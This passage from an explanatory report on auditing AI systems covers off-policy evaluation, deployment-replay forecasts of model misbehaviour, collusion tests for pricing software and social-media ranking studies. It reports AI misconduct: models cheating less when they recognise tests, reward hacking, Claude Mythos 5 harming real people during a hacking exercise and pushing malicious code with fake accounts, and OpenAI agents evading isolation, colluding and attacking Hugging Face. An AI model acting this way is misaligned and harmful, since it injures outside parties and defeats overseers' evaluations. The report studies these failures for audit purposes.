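An A record gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and a B record gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. The estimated share of viewers who would return is (900 × 1/9 × 0.2 + 100 × 9 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.47, or 47%.

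This figure is less precise than 1,000 records might suggest, because almost all of it comes from the 100 B records. The usual measure of the lost precision is the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 8,111, or about 123, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 123 records of the new policy itself. Its margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for 1,000 such records.

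If the old recommender had never offered B, the weight would be 0.9 divided by zero, and the auditor could not calculate an estimate. The auditor would have outcome data for only a tenth of the new policy's choices, so the return rate could be anything from 2% to 92%.

Tastes change over weeks, so the regulator needs to evaluate sequences of feeds, and the method quickly becomes less reliable as sequences get longer. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at each step. If the probabilities are the same on five evenings in a row, a viewer who got five varied feeds has a weight of 9⁵, or 59,049, and only one viewer in 100,000 got them. The regulator would need records of about 4.3 million viewers for an effective sample size of 123. Li and colleagues avoid this multiplication by comparing how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a certain action there. To work out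 those frequencies, the auditor has to estimate how the environment responds.

### Unrecorded reasons for a choice

The 47% also depends on the assumption that viewers who got varied feeds were otherwise like the rest. Importance weighting can give a badly wrong estimate when the log omits a *confounder*, such as the viewers' mood in the earlier example of sad videos.

Suppose the recommender can tell keen viewers from casual ones by how they scroll, which the log doesn't record. Keen viewers return 60% of the time and casual viewers 10%, whatever feed they get. The recommender gave B to 80 keen and 20 casual viewers, and A to 180 keen and 720 casual ones. This produces the return rates in the log, 50% for B and 20% for A. But since the feed makes no difference, the new policy would score 23%, the same as the old one and less than half the estimate. Collecting more records of the same kind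 would make the auditor more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

A recommender that chooses partly at random computes a probability for each option, and the company can log that probability at the moment of choice, a remedy that human decisions rarely allow. In the example, the recommender offered B with a probability of about 31% to keen viewers and 3% to casual ones. Using those probabilities in the formula gives an estimate of 23%, even though the log still doesn't show who was keen. Auditors should therefore ask for the logged probabilities. They don't help with a recommender that always shows its top-ranked list, because every alternative had a probability of zero.

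### Choosing extra tests

If the logs leave gaps, an auditor may be able to negotiate a small number of trials to fill them. Li and colleagues' method, CAD, works out which trials would be most informative. It measures how poorly the data match the new policy by

Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a),

where d(s, a) is how often the new policy would take action a in situation s, as a share of the total, and q(s, a) is the corresponding share in the data. A perfect match gives Ψ = 1. In the feed example Ψ is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1, or about 8.1, and dividing 1,000 records by 8.1 gives the effective sample size of 123 again. The table shows what another 100 observations would add.

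| Data | Ψ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 900 records of A, 100 of B | 8.1 | 123 |
| The same, plus 100 more ordinary records | 8.1 | 136 |
| The same, plus 100 trials of B | 4.5 | 246 |
| 1,000 records of A only | Infinite | No estimate |
| 1,000 records of A, plus 100 trials of B | 8.9 | 123 |

A hundred well-chosen trials double the effective sample size, while a hundred ordinary records add a tenth.

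In a system with many steps, the auditor can't always start a trial where data are sparse. To observe how someone with a strong interest in dieting videos reacts to a varied feed, the auditor may first have to show an ordinary viewer the feeds that create that interest. CAD therefore considers only trials that the environment makes possible. It estimates the environment's responses from the logs, calculates which states the new policy would reach, and picks the trial policy that minimises Ψ. After each batch of trials, it updates its estimates and chooses again. The paper's recommended setting uses three rounds.

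Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed trial policy and sufficiently accurate estimated frequencies, the average squared error of the estimated score is at most a constant times Ψ/n, where n is the total number of logged and trial runs. Their bound for the full adaptive method has extra terms for errors in the estimated frequencies and for a small number that the method adds to avoid dividing by almost zero. The estimate converges on the true score as data accumulate if those errors shrink fast enough and the logs and trials together cover everything the new policy does. In experiments on a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and driving logs from Waymo, CAD estimated scores more accurately than methods that used only logs or chose their trials differently.

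CAD's trials must run in the real environment, so the method reduces the access an auditor needs but doesn't eliminate it. For the recommender, the trials would also run on real people. A trial that created a strong interest in dieting videos would cause the harm under investigation, so a regulator might reasonably refuse to order it.

### Replaying real conversations

Auditors can use a rebuilt environment without involving anyone outside the audit. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to replay an AI agent's records. An investigator can step through the records without running anything, rerun the original plan on live systems (which may have changed since), or run a "mock" replay. In a mock replay, the investigator gives a new model the recorded outputs of the old agent's tools and compares the two models' conclusions. But those outputs are responses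 to the old agent's requests, so if the new model would have made a different request, the records don't contain the response.

OpenAI has checked how well a simple kind of replay predicts real behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, they run the same grader on the model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had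 updated their software after the model's release.

The replays usually predicted correctly whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing test. That test uses prompts that earlier models had handled badly, and it measures only disallowed content, so the comparison is limited to that. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replays got the direction right 84% of the time.

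The replays did less well at predicting exact rates. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the two correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But the rates changed so little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that assuming no change was about as accurate. The replays beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but were no more accurate on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were more accurate for 8.

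The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 redo conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the replay software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the 21-fold error looks more like an engineering fault than a limit of the method.

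Forecasts and real rates match closely, but both come from the same grader. Misbehaviour that the grader can't recognise would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. Better software would not fix this. Replays can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Even if a replay of that size contains no failures, the real rate could plausibly be as high as three in a million.

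### What replays leave out

In these replays the new model writes one reply and the conversation ends. In the researchers' early experiments, simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement. That may well hold for sexual content, which the grader can judge from a single reply, but it is much less likely to hold for a recommender that may be changing people's tastes. A replay could show what a new version would have recommended to each viewer, but it would start from a history the old version produced, and it couldn't show how viewers would respond because no one has watched the new recommendations.

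An auditor could use simulated viewers instead of real ones, but their tastes would change according to whatever rule the designer chose. The simulation would show harm only if that rule made narrow feeds narrow people's tastes. To choose the rule, the auditor would need the evidence about real viewers that the simulation was meant to replace.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside auditors generally can't get conversations from real use, because those are private. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Replays of 100,000 of these conversations correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would misbehave more. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For misbehaviour such as deception, the error was a factor of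 2.5 if the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 3.1 if it could not, though that difference may be due to chance. Outsiders typically can't read that reasoning. They could use such forecasts to decide what to investigate, but the forecasts are too rough to support a finding against a company.

Agents that edit files and send messages are harder to replay, because what happens next depends on systems outside the conversation. For a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools. A third model, asked to pick the real session out of a pair, at first mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close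 to the 50% expected if the third model could not tell the two apart.

Testing agents on live systems instead can cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left its internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

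### When a model takes the setting for a test

A rebuilt environment can mislead the auditor if the model can tell it from the real one, even if it is accurate in every respect that affects users. Some models act on what they believe their grader rewards, as the experiments with o3 showed, so they have a reason to behave well whenever they think they are being scored. A model whose goals differ from its developers' might also behave well in tests to avoid retraining. Even without either motive, a model may behave differently in tests because training taught it to be cautious with certain kinds of prompts.

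Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software could detect a test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured two of the cars on the road and found nitrogen oxide emissions 5 to 35 times the US limit, but the measurements did not reveal the cause. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, found it by analysing the firmware that controlled the engines. The code compared the distance driven over time with the profiles of official test cycles, and changed the exhaust treatment when the journey stopped matching them. Engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but a trained model can acquire a similar one without anybody intending it, and its weights would not contain the rule as code that an auditor could read.

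Most tests of language models are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of conventional test, but only about 5% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were typical clues. In alignment tests, the model under test reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. Replays had rates of test recognition within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three of the study's measures. This is probably the best argument for replays for an auditor worried about test recognition.

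Anthropic's newest models seem especially likely to recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most situationally aware of its recent models. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so awareness alone doesn't tell an auditor how much to discount the test results.

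Anthropic has tried to measure the link between test awareness and behaviour by using interpretability tools to look for signs of that awareness inside the model. According to the company's figures, as reported by cheema, the internal evidence linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Reading the transcripts alone would not have been enough, because Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5 doesn't always say when it is aware of being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude more generally in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their paper is the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming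 harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic accepts that this weakens its own conclusions. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, according to the company, Mythos 5.2's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection seems right, because a reader who knows only that awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts can't tell whether to expect slightly worse behaviour in deployment or much worse.

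### Measured effects on behaviour

In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

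The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task and the line that seemed most likely to have an effect, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is real, an auditor whose test was obviously a test would have measured about a fifth of the cheating. Other results in the same post are consistent with this. On a benchmark of temptations to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 did exploit flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

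A fall in bad behaviour from one model to the next could therefore come from better training or from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in their follow-up tests. Counting bad actions in more tests of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. An auditor with the weights could suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, much as Anthropic did with the representation of the grader in Fable 5. An auditor without the weights would need deployment records to compare with the test results.

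Models also make the opposite mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's hacking exercise in simulated copies of the original environment. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. Yet it often attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the defence a company could offer that such behaviour reveals little about deployment, where the model would know that the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning.

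## What data from deployed pricing and recommendation systems reveals

Records of a system deployed with real customers avoid the problem of the system recognizing a test, because nobody was testing it when it produced them. However, the auditor could not choose which situations the system faced. Researchers have made the most progress with pricing software, where the declared objective is nearly always profit and sales data contain most of what an auditor needs to calculate that profit.

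Competing pricing programs may keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, which economists call *algorithmic collusion*. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study of German petrol stations. Where two stations shared a local market and both adopted pricing software, their margins rose by 28%, while prices at local monopolies did not change. If the software had only judged demand better, it should have helped the monopolists too, so the result suggests that it weakened competition. But margins alone do not show how any station's software did this.

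### Regret as a test of competition

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses one seller's sales records and requires neither its code nor its rivals' records. A competitive seller charges whatever earns it the most given its rivals' prices, while a colluding seller gives up profit it could have made that day by undercutting them. The profit given up is called *regret*.

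Suppose a shop pays 4 for each unit of a product. At a price of 10, it sells 40 units a day and makes a profit of 240. At a price of 8, it sells 70 and makes 280. If demand conditions were the same throughout, each day at 10 earned 40 less than it would have at 8.

That figure could be too high if the shop charged 8 only on sunny days, when more people were out. The weather would then be a confounder, like the viewers' mood in the earlier example. The test therefore needs some randomness in the prices, and it applies importance weighting to the sales at each price.

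Sellers often know things about demand that the auditor doesn't, and the test has to allow for this. Hartline and colleagues use *calibrated regret*, which for T rounds of pricing is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)], where uₜ(p) = (p − c) xₜ(p).

Here pₜ is the price in round t, c is the unit cost, and xₜ(p) is what the shop would have sold at price p with its rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ replaces prices, for example "whenever the shop charged 10, charge 8 instead". Calibrated regret is the average gain from the best such rule.

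A simpler measure, *external regret*, compares the shop's profit with that of the best single price, and a colluding seller can have none. Suppose half the days are busy and half are quiet, and the shop can tell which is coming. On busy days, with demand as above, it charges 10 and makes 240. On quiet days it charges 6, sells 60 units and makes 120, so its average is 180 a day. A fixed price of 8 would make 280 on busy days but only 40 on quiet ones, if it sold 10 units then, for an average of 160. Fixed prices of 6 and 10 would do worse, assuming that 6 would sell 80 units on a busy day. The shop therefore has no external regret. But replacing 10 with 8 only on busy days would raise the average to 200, so the calibrated regret is 20 a day.

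*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a test based on external regret can miss prices above the competitive level, even when no seller has private information. In its example, one seller leads the other's learning algorithm, which is of a common type, to charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, yet the external regret of both shrinks towards zero.

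### When the auditor does not know the costs

The shop's profit depends on its costs, which a regulator may know only roughly. The regulator sets a range of plausible costs and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. In the example, a shop that usually charges 10 has lower regret when the regulator assumes a higher cost.

| Unit cost | Daily profit at 10 | Daily profit at 8 | Given up by charging 10 |
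|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 280 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 210 | 10 |
| 6 | 160 | 140 | 0 |

The two prices are equally profitable at a cost of about 5.33. If the regulator accepts any cost from 3 to 5, the shop's regret is still above zero. If the range goes up to 6, the regret falls to zero, although the shop's actual cost is 4.

A simulation in the 2025 paper shows that this can happen without anyone lying about costs. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning for a million rounds. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, the test estimated a regret of about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was 0.003, so a regulator who considered that cost plausible would have passed the seller.

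The remedy is evidence from outside the sales records, such as invoices or a study of the industry. Hartline and colleagues also suggest that vendors of pricing software could be required to log the costs that sellers enter.

### How much data and how much variation

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the resulting sales, and the probabilities from which the software drew the price. Ordinary sales ledgers rarely include these probabilities. If the software changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate them by pooling the prices from a period, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to check from the data that the change was slow enough.

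In the 2024 version of the test, the software must give every permitted price some chance in every round. Let k be the number of permitted prices, p̄ the highest of them and π the smallest probability that any price receives. To pass sellers whose regret is at most r and fail those whose plausible regret is at least 2r, with an error rate of α in each case, it is enough to have

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

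rounds. Suppose the shop has 100 visitors a day and draws a price for each of them, 10 with a probability of 90% and 8 with a probability of 10%. It gives up 0.40 per visitor at the higher price, or 0.36 on average. To detect this with 5% error, the formula asks for about 15 million visitors. The shop would need more than 400 years to collect them, but a website with 100,000 visitors a day would take five months. The formula gives a number that is certain to be enough, and a smaller one may do. Still, the 2025 paper concedes that the bound is large and that the method is better suited to online markets with frequent sales.

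Many sellers never try some prices, perhaps because they prefer 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version allows this but makes a worst-case assumption, that an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, it assumes that everyone would have bought. For a shop that only ever charged 10, it would assume that all 100 visitors would have bought at 8, for a profit of 400 instead of 280.

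In the reward tests, a gap like this could leave the verdict undecided. Here the seller must produce the evidence and fails without enough of it. Hartline and colleagues argue that this requirement is easy to meet, because almost any good pricing algorithm can add a small amount of random pricing at little cost.

### What a pass or a failure means

A pass means that, for at least one plausible cost, the seller's prices were close to the best response to its market during the period in the records. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and ends up running the competitive one, it passes even if the auditor knows about the coin. Hartline and colleagues accept this result and prove that a test using only observable data cannot evaluate the algorithm itself, only what it did on one occasion. A pass is therefore no guarantee of how the same software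 would price if a new rival entered the market.

Low regret also does not show that the owner's intentions were good. The owner may have wanted a cartel and failed to form one, or may have entered inflated costs into the software. Hartline and colleagues compare their approach to that of American courts, which cannot observe sellers' intentions and generally look for evidence of an express agreement.

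A failure has more possible explanations. The seller may be colluding, may have varied its prices too little, or may have bad software. Hartline and colleagues argue that good pricing algorithms are readily available, so a firm that wants profit has no reasonable business purpose in using a bad one. That is a fair argument for making the test a legal requirement, but much weaker support for finding that a given seller colluded, because firms do buy bad software.

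The test also assumes that a seller should maximise profit one round at a time. A program trained to maximise profit over a whole year may learn that rivals match every price cut, and so decline to cut. It would fail the test despite doing well by its own objective. Hartline and colleagues intend this, since they regard such outcomes as collusive. But the formula also counts the profit a shop gives up when it sells cheaply for a month to win regular customers. High regret can therefore rule out that a seller was maximising its immediate profit, under any plausible estimate of its costs, but the auditor needs other evidence to find out what it was maximising instead.

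### Examining the pricing algorithm itself

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties and that investigators look for those properties in the algorithm itself. They could read its code or feed it invented market conditions and observe the prices it set. An obvious candidate for prohibition is a rule that punishes a rival for cutting its price. An auditor with the software could hold costs and demand fixed, change only the rival's last price, and see whether the program retaliates. Sales records allow this comparison only if the rival happened to cut its price under otherwise similar conditions.

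Hartline and colleagues object to auditing code because it exposes trade secrets and explains little when a neural network sets the prices. Testing with invented inputs covers only a tiny share of the situations the program could face, and a dishonest firm could hide collusive behaviour, as Volkswagen hid its emissions. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also favours audits that use observable data rather than source code. However, *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that an authority with the code, the training data and full price histories is likely to find collusion more easily than one with less information.

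Even a perfect search for threats would miss some cases of high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study two sellers in a market where competition should drive prices down to cost. One can use any standard low-regret learning algorithm. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to its rival, so its program cannot contain a threat. If the second seller chooses that distribution even moderately well, both make large profits, and prices in the numerical results are at least about 74% of the monopoly level.

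An auditor who measured regret would catch the seller with the fixed distribution, but the learning algorithm can pass the same test. A regulator who audited only the learner would see competitive behaviour even though customers were paying close to the monopoly price. The theory guarantees competitive prices only if every seller has low calibrated regret, so an auditor has to collect records from all of them.

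Pricing data can also show signs of coordination where there is none. Hotels in a business district, for example, all raise their prices on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that a broad class of learning algorithms cannot always avoid producing information that is useful to their competitors, even when they learn to compete. They conclude that recent rules in California and New York, which try to suppress such exchanges, are at odds with how competitive algorithms learn. Prices that move together, or that carry information about a rival's next move, are therefore weak evidence of collusion.

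### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

The regret test works for pricing because everyone agrees that shops set prices to make a profit, while people disagree about what a recommender is for. If it is meant to serve its users, an auditor could compare its recommendations with what users say they want, but logs contain only what users clicked on and watched.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

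A list of the latest tweets from the accounts a person follows serves as a control for that person's own choices. If someone follows angry accounts, both this list and the one ranked by the algorithm will contain angry tweets, and only the difference between them is due to the algorithm. Without such a control, users' choices can be mistaken for the effect of a recommender. Studies of YouTube found that many viewers of extreme channels arrived through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, although researchers had earlier suspected the recommender of leading them there.

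The table gives the effect of the ranking algorithm compared with showing the latest tweets. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (both +0.24). Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the tweets it chose (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave similar results.

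Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking algorithm than with the latest tweets. Yet participants valued the political tweets it chose less than those in an unoptimised list. This result is hard to reconcile with a claim that the system ranked political tweets by what users said they wanted. It fits Twitter's disclosed objective of predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet.

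If angry tweets attract more replies, a system that predicts replies will promote them, whatever their effect on the reader. A system that had learned to promote anger itself might produce a similar list, so the study does not show that the algorithm had learned to do this. To tell the two systems apart, an auditor could use the weights to test how the ranking changes when a tweet becomes angrier but its predicted engagement stays the same.

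The study also provides little evidence about lasting changes in people's views. Participants reported their feelings just after reading each tweet, and the study captured each person's two lists at a single moment. Milli and colleagues cite experiments that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on political hostility over two weeks to three months. Those experiments could not capture slower effects, such as users learning to write what the algorithm promotes. The Twitter sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

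In an exploratory analysis, the researchers reordered each person's tweets by stated preference, and the resulting lists contained less anger and partisanship. Most of this reduction came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Even an objective based on stated preferences would therefore have side effects, which an auditor would have to measure separately.

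### Estimating changes in taste from logs

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tried to answer the harder question of whether a recommender changes what people want. Their method uses logged interactions to model how preferences change, then predicts how they would change under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. It compares the predicted preferences with "safe" reference points, such as people's initial preferences or those they would have developed under random recommendations. A developer can then penalise the recommender in training for shifting preferences too far from these reference points.

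In simulations, where the researchers knew the true preferences, the estimates correlated strongly with the truth and ranked the recommenders in the right order. Penalised recommenders also kept users much closer to the reference points. The researchers hoped the method would work on data from real users but had not applied it to any.

Real users' true preferences are not recorded, so a model's estimates of them cannot be checked directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether the model predicts behaviour correctly, which would give some confidence in its estimates of preferences. But to infer preferences, the method needs an assumption about how people choose between the items they see. Two models with different assumptions could predict the same clicks but disagree about whether a viewer's taste had changed or the viewer had just grown bored. The later Twitter study, which Carroll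 and Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2022 paper, both worked on, avoided this difficulty by asking people directly. A regulator could repeat such a survey with the same people over several months, ideally while the platform randomly varied their feeds.

### What X's published code allowed outsiders to check

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. An analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute found that the code was for a standard system for predicting engagement, like those of most major platforms, and that Twitter had not released the trained models or the data needed to reproduce them. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics added that key parameters and the list of inputs were missing or described only in general terms.

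Outsiders could still learn something about the objective. The system scored a tweet by predicting several kinds of reaction and giving each a number of points. According to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a reply the tweet's author engaged with counted for about +75 and a report to moderators for about −369, so one expected report cancelled out almost five such replies. Readers also found a rule in the code that multiplied the scores of verified accounts, and the first change a member of the public proposed was to reduce that multiplier.

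In January 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X users see, and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on the changes (PPC Land, 2026). In the code released later that month, X had replaced its hand-written rules with a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most language models, according to PPC Land. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the release lacked the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works.

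X made another release on 15 May 2026. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an anonymous code review, reports that the release included a small working model but not the weights X uses in production. Outsiders can use such a model to run the code from start to finish and see how the parts fit together, but they cannot assume that it ranks posts as the production model does.

The change of design makes code less useful as evidence. In 2023 anyone could read the line of code that boosted verified accounts. A system built around one large network could learn a similar preference from data and store it only in the weights, so the published code would look the same with or without it. An outsider could confirm that the published code contains no explicit boost, but would need the weights or data on what users see to find out whether some accounts get more exposure in practice.

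X had meanwhile made such data harder to get by closing the research API through which outside researchers had collected tweets, a decision the NYU centre criticised in *Twitter's Transparency Theater*. The Twitter study had used an API to get its list of latest tweets. Without comparable data, researchers can read what a ranking system is designed to predict but have trouble measuring what it promotes.

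### Company documents about engagement

Code and logs don't show which results a company's managers asked for, but lawsuits over the design of social media have made some evidence of this public. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) describes an October 2025 hearing at which a Los Angeles judge let plaintiffs' lawyers show internal documents from several companies in open court. More evidence emerged at trial in February 2026, when a 20-year-old woman argued that YouTube and Meta's Instagram had harmed her as a child.

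Several of the Meta documents name a metric. MLex reported that a slide deck on plans for 2017 described "time spent" as a "top line goal" and listed children under 13 as a "big bet". Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that other documents contained goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. In a separate federal trial in Oakland, the states suing Meta presented a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*.

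These are strong evidence that managers wanted people, especially teenagers, to spend more time on the product, but weaker evidence of what Meta trained any particular model to maximise. A company can set a goal for time spent and pursue it through notifications, new features or advertising, while its ranking model predicts likes and comments. But such a goal can also shape the ranking through the outer loop described earlier, if teams keep whichever version of the model raises time spent.

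The date and context of a company document also matter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. Lawyers for the plaintiff also showed more recent "milestones", in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed claims about these benchmarks, Daily Journal reported. Such figures can be targets that teams must reach or forecasts of what will happen anyway, and only targets are evidence of an objective. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose documents that help their case, so the exhibits are not a fair sample of what managers asked for.

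YouTube's lawyer relied on a different kind of record, telling the jury that the plaintiff had watched for an average of 29 minutes a day over five years, according to Fortune (2026). That figure is relevant to how much harm YouTube could have done her, but it is weak evidence of the company's aims, because some people will watch little even when a system is built to maximise viewing time.

An auditor who wants to connect a company's goals to its recommender should ask for records of its launch decisions. These would list the versions the company tested on users, the effect of each on time spent and on users' stated satisfaction, and which version it kept. If the company repeatedly chose versions that raised time spent and lowered satisfaction, those choices would be better evidence of what it selected for than a slide about its goals.

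## Two real investigations: transcripts without the model, and access like an employee's

Investigators who work inside a company can ask its staff for records like these, and can ask for more if they have new questions after reading the first batch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this at two companies in 2026. At OpenAI, it helped investigate an attack that had already happened, and could not run the model behind most of it. At Anthropic, METR's staff had nearly the same access as employees, but the company could remove evidence from what METR published.

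### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Many had impossible exercises, and they began looking together for ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got deep into its systems before it shut out the last of them on 13 July.

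Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board with over 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

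They could not query the main model, an unreleased research system that OpenAI called HPIM. HPIM accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work.

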